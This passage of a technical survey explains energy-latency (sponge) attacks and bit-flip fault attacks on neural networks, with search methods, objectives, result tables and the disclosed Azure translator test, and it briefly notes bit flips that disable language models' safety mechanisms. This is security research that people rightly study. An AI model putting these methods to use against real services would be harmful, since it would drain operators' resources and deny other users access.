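# Energy-latency attacks and hardware-fault attacks on deep neural networks

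## How a network spends energy and stores its weights, and what attackers can do

Energy-latency attacks and hardware-fault attacks both harm a deep neural network through the computer that runs it. An energy-latency attack makes the network spend more energy or time on inference (the use of a trained network to answer a new input), often without changing the answer. A hardware-fault attack flips bits in the memory that holds the network. Random flips do surprisingly little damage. One image classifier lost no more than 5% accuracy after random errors corrupted 2,600 of its 2.5 million parameters. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) cited that result and showed that a single well-chosen flip can make most networks lose over 90% of their accuracy. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced inputs that push a network towards its worst-case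 energy use and running time. To their knowledge, this was the first denial-of-service attack on the machine-learning part of a system.

### What a forward pass costs

A deep neural network is a chain of layers, each with a matrix of numbers called weights. The weights are set during training and don't change during inference, when the network makes predictions. The first layer multiplies the input by its weight matrix, usually adds an offset, and applies a simple non-linear function to each result. The resulting numbers, called activations, are the input to the next layer, and this repeats until the last layer produces a prediction. One run through the whole network is called a forward pass. The most common non-linear function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zeros, which some hardware can skip. The networks that Hong and colleagues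 examined range from one with about 22,000 parameters, which recognises handwritten digits, to one with 138 million, which recognises objects in photographs.

Shumailov and colleagues write the energy of a pass as

E = (static power + dynamic power) × time

A chip loses static power through leakage in its transistors whenever it is on, and it loses more when it is hot. It uses dynamic power for switching, and this power grows with the voltage, the clock frequency and the share of the circuit that is active. Someone who can only send inputs cannot directly control the voltage or frequency. But they can influence how many arithmetic operations and memory accesses an input causes, which determine the active share and the running time. Temperature and frequency then change as a side effect when the chip's power management reacts to the load.

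Fetching data from memory uses far more energy than arithmetic. For their simulated accelerator, Shumailov and colleagues assume that fetching one 32-bit value from DRAM, the main memory, takes 1,950 picojoules, roughly 500 times the 3.7 picojoules for one floating-point multiplication. Those figures are for an old 45-nanometre manufacturing process, so the ratio on a current chip will differ. Still, an input that forces extra memory accesses can use much more energy than one would estimate by counting multiplications.

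Energy and time also do not rise by the same factor. In the same experiments on language tasks, the energy factor was 1.15 to 1.62 times the time factor. A chip that overheats lowers its clock speed, which cuts its power draw but lengthens the run, and Shumailov and colleagues saw total energy rise when this happened.

### Which costs depend on content

In a plain image classifier, energy use depends almost entirely on input size. Preprocessing crops or scales every picture to the same dimensions, and the architecture fixes the number of multiplications, so hardware that performs all of them uses about the same energy on every picture. Energy-latency attacks need a system where some inputs take more energy or time than others of the same size. The energy gap, the difference between a network's average and worst-case energy use for inputs of the same size, measures how far an attack could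 raise energy use above the average.

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and the share of zeros among a network's activations is called its activation sparsity. Some accelerators save energy by skipping multiplications by zero and compressing zeros on their way to and from memory, so an input that produces fewer zeros takes more energy to process. Attackers can exploit this only on hardware that treats zeros this way. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ordinary dense routines on commodity graphics processors generally do not skip arbitrary zeros, so attackers gain little there by reducing sparsity.

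Other networks are designed to vary the amount of computation. An early-exit network stops once the prediction at an intermediate layer is confident enough, so it uses fewer layers on easy inputs. If an input keeps confidence too low at every intermediate layer, the network runs all its layers and saves no computation.

Energy use varies most in text generation. A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces its output one token at a time. Each token requires additional computation, and generation ends only when the model emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches the operator's limit. The length of the output depends on the prompt and is not known in advance. The number of input tokens also varies, though less. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a rare 16-letter word that splits into four tokens when spelled correctly and seven with a single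 typo.

The last exception is non-maximum suppression (NMS), which runs after the network itself. An object detector proposes many overlapping candidate boxes for each object in a picture, and NMS removes the duplicates by comparing boxes with one another. The amount of computation this takes depends on how many candidates the detector proposes for that picture.

In common implementations of NMS, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of candidate boxes, so ten times the boxes can mean up to a hundred times the comparisons. In text generation, as Gu and colleagues describe it, computation grows linearly with the number of output steps, and an attack works by adding many extra steps. Both attacks use the same mechanism, which Gu and colleagues call intermediate-work amplification. Some stage inside the system receives more items than it would from a normal input of the same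 outward size. An earlier survey, *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025), supports this, since most of the attacks it catalogues increase the number of non-zero activations, active layers, decoder calls or surviving boxes.

### How memory holds a weight

The fault attacks start from the weights themselves. In the networks of the early studies a weight is usually a 32-bit floating-point number, the computer's version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent and 23 bits give the mantissa, the digits of the number:

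value = ± (1 + mantissa fraction) × 2^(exponent field − 127)

The weight 0.15625, for instance, equals 1.25 × 2^−3. Its sign bit is 0, its mantissa fraction is 0.25, and its exponent field holds 124, because the format adds 127 to every exponent to avoid storing negative exponents.

The effect of flipping one of a weight's 32 bits depends heavily on which bit it is. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the weight by about one part in ten million, and flipping the highest mantissa bit changes it by at most half. Flipping the sign bit turns 0.15625 into −0.15625, which is still a small number. Flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides the weight, by 2 for the lowest bit and by 2^128 for the highest, so one flip can make a weight large enough to far outweigh everything else a layer computes.

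Many deployed networks store weights more compactly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes quantised models as typically using 8-bit integers, or even 4-bit representations, instead of 32-bit floats to save memory and computation. In the usual 8-bit scheme, memory holds a whole number between −128 and 127 for each weight and a scale factor that many weights share, and the two are multiplied to give the weight. The integer has no exponent, so flipping its lowest bit changes it by one step and flipping its highest bit changes it by 128 steps, half of the whole range. A flip can therefore make a weight badly wrong but cannot move it outside the range available to weights with the same scale factor. This removes the easiest target but does not make the network safe, since the single-flip attack in *SBFA* (2025) works on language models with integer weights as well as on those with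 floating-point weights.

While a model is serving requests, its weights sit in DRAM. Each DRAM cell is a tiny capacitor whose charge represents a 0 or a 1. The cells lie in a grid of rows and columns, and to read any of them the chip activates the entire row, copying its contents into a buffer. Capacitors leak, so the chip has to recharge every row at regular intervals. Activating one row very frequently can disturb the charge in the rows beside it until a bit flips, a fault called Rowhammer. Normal operation never rewrites the weights, so the flipped bit stays wrong, and every later answer that uses that weight is computed with the wrong value.

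### Wrong answers and late answers

Security researchers distinguish integrity, whether a system's outputs are right, from availability, whether people can get those outputs when they need them. In the NIST taxonomy, an attacker who commits an integrity violation forces a model to perform against its intended objectives and produce predictions that suit the attacker. NIST lists energy-latency attacks under availability breakdowns, which disrupt other people's "timely and reliable access" to the service.

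A sponge input is a single well-formed request of ordinary size that causes far more work than its size suggests, whereas a classical denial-of-service attack exhausts the network connection with a flood of requests. Gu and colleagues compare sponge inputs with older attacks that feed a program the input on which its algorithm is slowest. The attack may leave the prediction unchanged, often by design, so an operator who monitors only accuracy can miss it.

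Bit-flip attacks usually target integrity. *TFL* (2026) traces this work from flips that collapse a network's overall performance, to flips that make it misclassify selected inputs, to flips that disable a language model's safety mechanisms.

These categories overlap. NIST also counts attacks that alter a model's parameters until its accuracy collapses as availability attacks, presumably because a classifier that guesses at random is useless. By that standard, much of the bit-flip literature concerns availability, although it mostly discusses integrity. Some bit flips also cause delays. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) uses them to start endless generation loops in mixture-of-experts models, language models that send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks.

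### What the attacker touches, knows and can measure

A language model can run too long because of a crafted prompt, a planted document that the system retrieves while answering, poisoned training data or a flipped bit in its weights. The extra computation is much the same in each case, but the attacker needs different access, so Gu and colleagues distinguish the computation from what they call the delivery channel, the route by which the attacker triggers it.

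The channel also determines how long the damage lasts. A crafted prompt harms the operator each time someone sends it. A planted document works whenever the system retrieves it, and may harm an innocent user. Poisoned training data changes the weights permanently, so restarting the server reloads the same bad weights. A bit flipped in DRAM affects all later requests until the operator reloads the weights from a clean file.

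Shumailov and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit inputs without a rate limit but has no physical access to the machine. Hong and colleagues assume that the attacker can run a program on the same physical computer as the victim. In their setting, a cloud provider places two customers' virtual machines on one host, so both share the same memory chips.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its structure and weights, a black-box attacker knows neither, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Full knowledge is a strong assumption for a commercial service, but NIST says the main reason to study it is to test systems against the worst case. The assumption is realistic for models whose weights are openly published.

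Energy-latency attacks also depend on what the attacker can measure. An attacker who cannot see the weights can still send queries, time the responses and keep the inputs that took longest. Shumailov and colleagues call this the interactive black-box setting. Their third attacker, the blind attacker, cannot query the target or measure anything, and has to reuse inputs that worked on another model.

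Hong and colleagues use "blind" differently, for an attacker who can cause bit flips but cannot choose where they land. A surgical attacker, by contrast, can flip a chosen bit. The blind fault attacker may have perfect information about the network, whereas a blind sponge attacker lacks information but has complete control over the input. Hong and colleagues find that white-box knowledge gives the blind fault attacker no significant advantage, since the attacker cannot target the weights they know to be fragile.

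### Two measures of damage

For energy-latency attacks the usual measure is the amplification factor. In the definition that Gu and colleagues give,

amplification factor = cost of the attacked input ÷ median cost of matched benign inputs

The factor can be calculated from time, energy, operations or tokens. "Matched" means the same model, hardware, batch size, generation settings and number of simultaneous requests. When the attacker has made the input by altering a clean one, the denominator is the value measured for the clean original. Without matching, an attacker could raise the factor merely by sending a longer text.

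Ranking attacks by their published factors would mean very little, because the factors vary with the task, the hardware, and whether energy or time is measured. On a pronoun-resolution task with inputs of size 50, one set of sponge inputs from Shumailov and colleagues raised energy 26.6-fold on a graphics processor and 14.2-fold on their simulated accelerator, while running time rose 20.6-fold. On a grammar task with short inputs, energy rose by 11% and measured time fell slightly.

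A slowdown factor also depends heavily on the baseline. The most famous factor in the field, a 6,000-fold slowdown of Microsoft's translation service, reflects a rise from about 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. A model that normally runs for 30 seconds and takes five minutes under attack slows by a factor of only 10, yet it loses far more time. Factors also depend on whether a paper measures a single stage or the whole system. If a stage that accounts for a tenth of the running time becomes ten times slower, the whole system takes 1.9 times as long. Shumailov and colleagues found that energy and latency sometimes differed by up to a factor of ten even between two servers with similar configurations. Most papers also don't report what resources the attacker needed, and Gu and colleagues consider this the most useful omission for the field to fix.

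Bit-flip studies measure lost accuracy. Hong and colleagues define the relative accuracy drop, or RAD, as

RAD = (accuracy before the fault − accuracy after it) ÷ accuracy before the fault

A classifier whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has a RAD of 0.25. In the study, a flip counts as seriously damaging when RAD exceeds 0.1, and a parameter counts as vulnerable when flipping at least one of its bits can do that much damage. The 0.1 threshold is a convention, and is low compared with the near-total collapses the study also reports.

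RAD is easier to compare across papers than the amplification factor, but its value for a network reduced to guessing depends on the number of classes. A classifier with ten equally common classes is right 10% of the time when it guesses, so a fall from 90% accuracy to pure guessing gives a RAD of 0.89. With a thousand classes, the same fall gives 0.999, even though both networks are equally useless afterwards.

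## Sponge examples: inputs that cost more energy and time

Shumailov and colleagues posted their work on sponge examples in June 2020 and presented it in 2021 at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy. They looked for inputs whose content increases a network's workload, either by giving a text model more tokens to process or by reducing the number of zeros among an image classifier's activations. Increasing the token count raised the energy use of some translation models about thirtyfold. Reducing the number of zeros added only a few per cent to the energy use of image classifiers.

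### More tokens in, more tokens out

A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, works from a fixed dictionary of common words and word fragments. A familiar word usually becomes one token, and an unfamiliar one becomes several. The rare word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens (ath, az, agor, aphobia), but misspelling it as "Athazagoraphpbia" produces seven (ath, az, agor, aph, p, bi, a). An attacker doesn't have to stay close to real words, and the paper also gives a 16-character string in which every character is a separate token. All three inputs have the same length, so a limit on the number of characters can't distinguish between them.

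The output matters more. Each step of a translation depends on all the input tokens and on everything the model has written so far. For a given model, the cost of generation therefore grows roughly as

input tokens × output tokens

If an attacker raises a 16-character input from 4 tokens to 16 and the output from 5 tokens to 50, the longer input multiplies the computation by 4 and the longer output multiplies it by 10, for a total factor of 40. Sixteen characters rarely make more than 16 tokens, but the output can keep growing until it reaches the operator's limit.

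### How the search works

An attacker can't change a letter by a tiny amount and see whether the cost goes up slightly, which rules out the usual gradient methods for text. Shumailov and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead, a form of trial and error that keeps the best attempts and recombines them:

1. The attacker fills a pool with random strings, typically 1,000 of them.
2. The attacker runs every string through the model and records what it costs. This cost is the string's fitness.
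3. The most expensive tenth of the pool become parents.
4. In crossover, the attacker joins the left part of one parent to the right part of another, and sometimes swaps the two parts.
5. In mutation, the attacker changes some of the words at random. The children form the next pool, and the process returns to step 2.

Only the fitness measure depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker estimates the number of operations from the model's structure and weights, while an interactive black-box attacker measures time or energy. On an English–French translator, black-box searches using either measure found sponge examples, and inputs selected for running time also raised the estimated energy use on a different chip. Energy was the steadier measure because running time depends on what else the hardware is doing. The experiments ran for up to 1,000 rounds, but almost all the gains came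 within the first 100.

The random swap in step 4 slightly reduced the number of tokens lost when two strings were joined. The best strings contained separator characters that broke words into more tokens, but joining two such strings sometimes put two ordinary characters side by side, where they could merge into one token.

For images, crossover takes each pixel from either parent according to a random mask. Mutation needed more care than with text because adding noise to every pixel washed out the features that made the parents take more energy to process, so the researchers changed only 1% of the pixels. They also kept images from at least 20 classes in the pool, because some classes produce many more non-zero activations than others.

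Pixel values vary almost continuously, so a white-box attacker can also use gradients on images. The attacker minimises

− Σ ‖a_l‖₂

where a_l is the list of activations in layer l and ‖a_l‖₂ is its length as a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Minimising the negative sum makes activations larger across all the layers at once, with the aim of leaving fewer zeros for the hardware to skip. The fit is loose, though. A layer with activations (3, 4, 0) has length 5 and one zero, while (1, 1, 1) has length 1.7 and no zeros, so the objective prefers the layer that is cheaper to process.

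Neither method proves that it has found the input that uses the most energy or time. Gu and colleagues use "worst case" only for a proven maximum, and note that most studies in this field only find inputs that use a lot of energy or time.

### What happened to language models

Shumailov and colleagues ran their experiments on an Intel server processor, an Nvidia GeForce 1080 Ti graphics card and a simulated accelerator chip that skips zeros. The simulator counts operations and memory accesses and converts them into energy, so its energy figures are estimates, and it gives no running times. The language models they tested were RoBERTa, which classifies text, and several translation models. They compared sponge examples with ordinary sentences from the evaluation data and with random strings of the same size.

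The table gives the costs relative to ordinary text, with white-box sponge examples.

| Task and input size | Random text, GPU energy | Sponge, GPU energy | Sponge, simulated chip energy | Sponge, GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar, 50 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 1.53 | 1.27 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another, 50 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 1.51 | 1.30 |
| Resolving pronouns, 50 | 13.50 | 26.64 | 14.22 | 20.56 |
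| English–French translation, 15 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 4.74 | 3.89 |
| English–German translation (WMT16), 15 | 1.55 | 27.84 | 30.83 | 24.18 |
| English–German translation (WMT18), 15 | 1.36 | 30.81 | 30.55 | 26.49 |
| English–Russian translation, 15 | 2.76 | 26.43 | 25.26 | 22.85 |

WMT16 and WMT18 are data sets from an annual translation competition. On the WMT16 model an ordinary input took 8.6 joules on the graphics card and a sponge example took 239 joules, while the running time rose from 0.09 to 2.09 seconds. (The paper labels these times as milliseconds, which must be a slip. Using 239 joules in 2 milliseconds would take more than 100 kilowatts, and the card has a limit of 250 watts.)

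Random text already uses more energy than ordinary text, and on some tasks searching for sponge examples adds little. On the grammar task, random strings used 1.86 times as much energy as ordinary sentences, and sponge examples used 2.06 times as much. RoBERTa generates no text in this task, so the attacker can inflate only the input, and random strings already do this because they contain few words from the tokeniser's dictionary. Shumailov and colleagues compare sending random text to barrage jamming, which blocks a radio channel with noise. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and no queries beforehand.

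In English–German translation, by contrast, random strings took at most 1.55 times as much energy or time as ordinary text, while the search found inputs that took around 30 times as much. Random strings already inflate the input, so most of the extra energy and time probably went into the output, because the search found inputs that made the translator keep generating text. The pronoun task doesn't fit this explanation well. RoBERTa generates no text there either, yet the search still found inputs that took twice as much as random strings.

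Shumailov and colleagues tested a blind attack by running sponge examples from the WMT16 English–German model on three other translation models. The inputs raised GPU energy use by factors of 1.75 to 2.81 on those models, compared with a factor of 41 on the original model (in a separate run from the one in the table).

The transferred inputs would still hurt an operator by doubling the cost of a service, but random strings do about as well. The transferred inputs multiplied energy use by 2.81 on the English–French model and 2.68 on the English–Russian one, compared with 2.72 and 2.76 for random text. They had a clear lead only on the other English–German model, at 1.75 against 1.36. These figures come from different runs, so the small differences mean little. Still, the results suggest that the effect that transfers comes mainly from the longer input, and that an attacker who wants very long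 outputs has to search on the target model itself.

Readers may see other figures for the energy increase in this study. In the abstract of their first version, Shumailov and colleagues claimed that energy use rose by a factor of 10 to 200 on vision and language models. The final abstract gives a factor of 30 for language models, which agrees with the table, and describes the effect on vision models as less pronounced.

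### The test on Microsoft's translator

Shumailov and colleagues tested the black-box search on a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure translator. They knew nothing about the model and could measure only the response time, which included any network delay. Every input had 50 characters, the pool held 500 inputs, and each run lasted 50 rounds. Four consecutive runs all found slow inputs. The slowest took about 6 seconds, compared with an average of 1 millisecond for ordinary text.

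Azure translated some of the 50-character inputs into text thousands of characters long, so the cause was evidently the same as in the laboratory. A filter that rejects low-confidence output would have accepted these translations, because Azure gave them confidence scores above 0.9.

The factor of 6,000 compares the slowest response with an average one, and the baseline is suspiciously low. The researchers' own translation models took between 90 and 310 milliseconds for short ordinary inputs on a graphics card. Azure may have had much faster hardware, or it may have answered ordinary sentences from a cache, a store of earlier results. The researchers suspected a cache because inputs that had been slow became fast when they sent them again. If some of the baseline responses came from a cache, the factor partly measures the difference between looking up a translation and computing one. Against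 a baseline of 90 milliseconds, 6 seconds would be a factor of 67. The cache explanation is a guess, since nobody outside Microsoft could inspect the system, but the 50-character request took 6 seconds either way.

The test also did not measure energy use or the effect on other customers. The researchers expected energy use to have risen by a factor in the thousands too, but they had no way to check. To limit the harm, they sent one request at a time, at night in the data centre's time zone, so they demonstrated a slow request but not an actual denial of service. Azure accepted inputs of up to 10,000 characters, so a less careful attacker could have sent much longer ones.

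The experiments and testing took about 200,000 paid queries. Limiting the number of requests would slow down such a search, but it would give little protection once the attacker has found a sponge example, because each request would then use far more energy and time than the limit was designed for. The researchers told Microsoft about the weakness, and together they added sponge examples to a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning maintained by the research organisation MITRE. As a defence, the researchers propose stopping any inference that exceeds a preset limit on energy or time.

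### Images and the missing zeros

An attacker has much less scope to increase the energy use of image classifiers. Their inputs have a fixed size, so the attacker can only reduce activation sparsity. Shumailov and colleagues tested this attack on seven classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and estimated the energy with their simulator.

The gradient method produced images that took between 1.2% and 3.6% more energy to process than natural photographs. The genetic search did worse on six of the seven networks, and on MobileNet, a small network for phones, its images took slightly less energy than natural ones.

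Such an attack can at most cancel the energy saved by skipping and compressing zeros. On the simulated chip, these techniques reduced the energy for a natural image on ResNet-18, a common classifier, to 87.1% of what it would otherwise be. An input that produced no zeros would therefore use 1 ÷ 0.871 = 1.15 times as much energy as a natural one. Across the seven networks, this maximum increase ranges from 15% to 41%. The best sponge images for ResNet-18 raised the figure from 87.1% to 89.9%, about a fifth of the way to 100%. Shumailov and colleagues say in their conference slides that they "fully negated benefits from acceleration" for some vision tasks, but the energy figures in the paper don't support that, since the highest for any of the seven networks is 89.9%.

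The effect is hard to detect on real hardware. Sponge images for MobileNet used 1.5% more energy on a CPU, and establishing this difference took about 100 measurements of each kind of image after the temperature had settled. On a GPU, energy readings varied by more than 15% between measurements, so the researchers could not evaluate the attack there.

Unlike random text, random images take less energy to process than natural photographs, by several per cent on ResNet-18, because they activate fewer neurons. The energy used for a natural image also depends on its class. On ResNet-18, pictures of greenhouses and howler monkeys produce the fewest zero activations, and pictures of wings and spotlights produce the most. An attacker could raise consumption a little by sending only ordinary photographs from the classes that use the most energy.

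*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) explains why some images produce so few zero activations. It reports that sponge images, and the natural photographs that take the most energy to process, have large areas of nearly uniform colour. This seems surprising, because one would expect a plain picture to activate the network less.

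The explanation involves three operations that follow one another in these networks. A convolution slides small pattern detectors over the picture. On a flat surface the detectors find no pattern, so their outputs all lie close to zero. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts these outputs with constants fixed during training:

output = γ × (x − μ) ÷ s + β

Here μ and s are the average and the spread that the network recorded during training, and γ and β are numbers it learned. Finally, ReLU turns negative values into zeros. When γ is positive, a value x survives ReLU if it is larger than the threshold

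θ = μ − β × s ÷ γ

In common networks this threshold is more often negative than positive. In an invented example, μ = 0, s = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0.2, so θ = −0.2. If a flat image gives convolution outputs between −0.1 and 0.1, all of them exceed the threshold and none becomes zero. If a detailed image gives outputs spread evenly between −2 and 2, only 55% exceed the threshold. The flat image produces weaker activations but more nonzero ones, and the hardware can skip only exact zeros.

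To test the explanation, Müller and Quiring generated images of almost uniform colour without any search. On ResNet-18, these images made 71.0% of the activations after ReLU non-zero, compared with 59.2% for natural photographs, 66.8% for the genetic search and 67.2% for the gradient method. On the other six networks, the uniform images came close to or beat the older methods. They took practically no time to make, whereas the genetic search needed between 25 and 106 minutes per image. Choosing the most energy-intensive photographs from ImageNet's validation set also worked, although less well on some networks, and these images look entirely harmless. Both kinds of image kept much of their effect when moved to another classifier, as one would expect if the cause is a sequence of operations that all seven networks share.

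Müller and Quiring replicated half of the original claim. They rebuilt both of the earlier attacks and got similar shares of non-zero activations, slightly higher for the genetic search, but they didn't measure energy. In the original simulation, raising the non-zero share on ResNet-18 from 59.6% to 68.5% increased energy by 3.1%. If energy keeps rising at that rate, the flat images would use about 4% more energy than natural ones, which is far too little to disrupt anything.

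They also doubt that better-designed images would work much better. An input has less control over the activations in deeper layers, and the detectors in the first layers respond to different patterns, so it is hard to find one image that triggers them all.

*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) describes a failed attempt on another kind of vision model, the object detector. *Phantom Sponges* first tried to find one fixed perturbation that would make the forward pass of YOLO, a popular detector, use more resources. When that failed, it attacked the processing of candidate boxes instead. Raptis and Stratigopoulos think attacks on the forward pass are hard because a dense network performs essentially the same number of multiplications on every input. The failure is weaker evidence about images that an attacker optimises one at a time, as in the original study.

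Other attacks target the model instead of the input. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (2022) describes an attack that corrupts the training process, and the later SkipSponge attack edits the weights of a trained network.

### Spiking networks

The effect on image classifiers is small because the hardware saves little energy by skipping zeros. Spiking neural networks, however, are designed to save energy when neurons are inactive. Their neurons send brief signals, called spikes, only when their accumulated input reaches a threshold. On neuromorphic chips, which are built for these networks, a neuron that doesn't spike requires almost no computation. This suits small battery-powered devices that process camera or microphone input continuously, but it also lets an attacker increase the computation by causing more spikes.

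Raptis and Stratigopoulos count this work in synaptic operations. Each spike causes one operation for every connection leading out of the neuron, so

synaptic operations = sum over all neurons of (spikes × outgoing connections)

They attacked three networks, which recognise handwritten digits, hand gestures and spoken digits. The first two use data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness rather than whole pictures. All the inputs are long lists of zeros and ones that mark whether an event occurred at a given place and time.

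Their stronger attack makes a separate sponge input for each clean one. A gradient search flips events on or off to make every neuron spike as often as possible, keep the output neuron for the original answer active, and change few events. Synaptic operations rose by a factor of 1.50 for the handwritten digits, 1.61 for the spoken digits and 2.60 for the gestures. The network kept its original answer for at least 98% of the inputs in all three cases.

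Raptis and Stratigopoulos report that an earlier attack, SpikeAttack (2022), increased the number of spikes by factors of about 1.7 to 2.5. SpikeAttack used ordinary images converted into spikes, so the results aren't directly comparable.

The per-input attack took about four minutes on average to find the best sponge input for one gesture on an Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre graphics card. The recording of a gesture lasts 1.45 seconds. An attacker would need that much computing power and would have to intercept the sensor's data before it reached the network, and still could not keep up. The researchers therefore treat the attack as an upper bound on what input attacks can do.

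The other attack uses one fixed pattern of flipped events for all inputs. The attacker computes it in about a minute from ten training examples per class, and could then deliver it through a tampered sensor driver, or perhaps through a fixed light in the camera's field of view. It's much weaker, with factors of 1.19, 1.24 and 1.09 for the handwritten digits, spoken digits and gestures. It's also easier to notice because accuracy fell by 8.0, 10.35 and 5.6 percentage points. The search for a fixed pattern can't preserve the original answers as the per-input search does, because the correct class differs between examples and the adjustments cancel out. Both attacks assume white-box access.

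Nobody measured the energy on a chip. Raptis and Stratigopoulos multiplied the number of operations by 23.6 picojoules, the published figure for Intel's first Loihi chip:

energy ≈ synaptic operations × 23.6 picojoules

For the gesture network, this estimate is 8.98 millijoules for a clean input, 22.22 for a per-input sponge and 9.79 for an input with the fixed pattern. It leaves out the chip's static power and the energy for updating each neuron's internal state. An attack that adds only spikes may not increase either much. If so, the total energy used by a real device would rise by a smaller factor than the number of operations.

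Even if the reported figures are accurate, the fixed pattern has a modest practical effect. A device that classifies one gesture per second would use an extra 70 joules a day, or about 7 watt-hours a year, which is roughly half of what a smartphone battery holds. The per-input attack would drain about 16 times as much if an attacker could run it fast enough.

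## DeepSloth: keeping adaptive networks from saving work

An attacker who keeps an early-exit network from stopping early can increase its computation far more than sponge images increase that of an ordinary classifier. The increase is limited, though, because no input can make the network run more layers than it has.

Each exit is a small classifier attached to an intermediate layer. It gives every class a probability, and the network stops there if the highest probability, called the confidence, exceeds a threshold. Some networks instead stop when the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over the classes, is low enough. If no earlier exit meets the criterion, the network uses the last exit's prediction.

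Suppose a network has four exits, after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the full computation, and a confidence threshold of 0.9. A clear photograph of a dog gives a confidence of 0.70 at the first exit and 0.95 at the second, so the network stops there at half the cost. If 60% of ordinary images stop at the first exit, 20% at the second, 10% at the third and 10% at the last, the average cost is

0.6 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.1 × 75% + 0.1 × 100% = 42.5%

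Now an attacker alters the dog picture slightly, and the confidences at the first three exits fall to 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, so the network runs to the end. If the attacker can do this to every image, the average computation rises to 100% of the full network's, an amplification factor of 2.35.

In *ILFO*, Haque, Chauhan and colleagues (2020) describe what was, to their knowledge, the first attack on the energy use of adaptive networks. The networks they attacked switch off parts of the model when an input doesn't need them. The attack uses a network's intermediate outputs to estimate how much energy an input will take, then alters the picture to increase it. This made the networks perform up to 100% of the operations they would otherwise have skipped. *GradAuto* (2022), which describes a later attack on such networks, reports that ILFO removed more than 80% of the savings on SkipNet. SkipNet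 has gates that decide whether each block of layers runs, and the altered picture opens more of them. If a network normally skips half its work, losing 80% of that saving raises its computation from 50% to 90% of the full amount.

### Flattening the confidence

In *A Panda?* (2020), Hong, Kaya and colleagues systematically studied early exits. They presented their attack, DeepSloth, at a machine-learning conference in 2021. Hong also led the 2019 study of single bit flips. For DeepSloth, the team converted three common image classifiers, VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet, into early-exit networks with 14, 27 and 14 exits respectively. A fourth network, MSDNet, was designed for early exits and has six.

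To compare networks, the researchers plot the share of images that have exited against the share of the full computation used. They call the area under this curve the early-exit efficacy. In the example above, the curve is at 0 until the first exit, then at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, so the area is 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9) = 0.575. This equals the average share of computation saved, 100% − 42.5% = 57.5%. The published values differ slightly because the researchers join the points with straight lines.

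Attacks designed only to cause wrong answers don't slow adaptive networks, and often make them faster. One such attack cut the accuracy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, to 10%, while the network's early-exit efficacy rose from 0.77 to 0.85. The early exits gave wrong answers with high confidence, so the network stopped early.

DeepSloth aims for uncertainty instead. For an image x, it searches for a small change v that minimises

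Σ L(F_i(x + v), u)

where the sum runs over the early exits, F_i(x + v) is the list of probabilities at exit i, and u is the uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. L is the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch that is smallest when the two distributions agree. With ten classes, complete success leaves each early exit with a confidence of 0.1, the lowest possible. A uniform distribution also has the highest possible entropy, so the same objective defeats both stopping rules. No pixel may change by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, about 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

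The table shows the results when the attacker has full knowledge of the network. The thresholds are set so that the speedup lowers the network's accuracy by at most 5% in relative terms. Tiny ImageNet is a harder set of photographs.

| Network and images | Efficacy before | Efficacy under attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 85% | 17% |
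| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 88% | 13% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 87% | 12% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.52 | 0.00 | 87% | 19% |
| MSDNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 55% | 7% |
| VGG-16, Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.00 | 57% | 2% |
| MobileNet, Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.02 | 57% | 6% |
| ResNet-56, Tiny ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.00 | 51% | 7% |

The attack reduces efficacy by 90–100% in every case, but the added computation varies widely. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 normally does roughly a quarter of the full computation, so the attack makes it do about four times as much. On Tiny ImageNet, the network normally saves much less, so the attack increases its computation by a factor of only about 1.6.

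Hong, Kaya and colleagues report a 75–99% loss of accuracy, which must be relative, since accuracy on Tiny ImageNet starts below 60%. An operator who checks the answers would quickly notice such a loss, but the attacker can avoid most of it by shifting the target distribution slightly towards the correct class. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, this version kept accuracy at 81% and still reduced efficacy to 0.02.

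The attack gets much weaker when the attacker can't tailor it to each image and network. Adding one fixed pattern to every image lowered the efficacy of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 from 0.77 to 0.62. Attack images made on an MSDNet lowered it to 0.63, whereas those made on VGG-16 barely affected the MSDNet (0.89 to 0.87). Images made on an MSDNet also cut the average saving of SkipNet, which has no early exits, from about 50% to 32%.

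### The split between device and cloud

Finding the change for one image takes many passes through the network, so the attacker does more computation than the victim wastes. Hong, Kaya and colleagues acknowledge that this might make the attack unattractive, so they looked at a setting where sending data uses the most resources.

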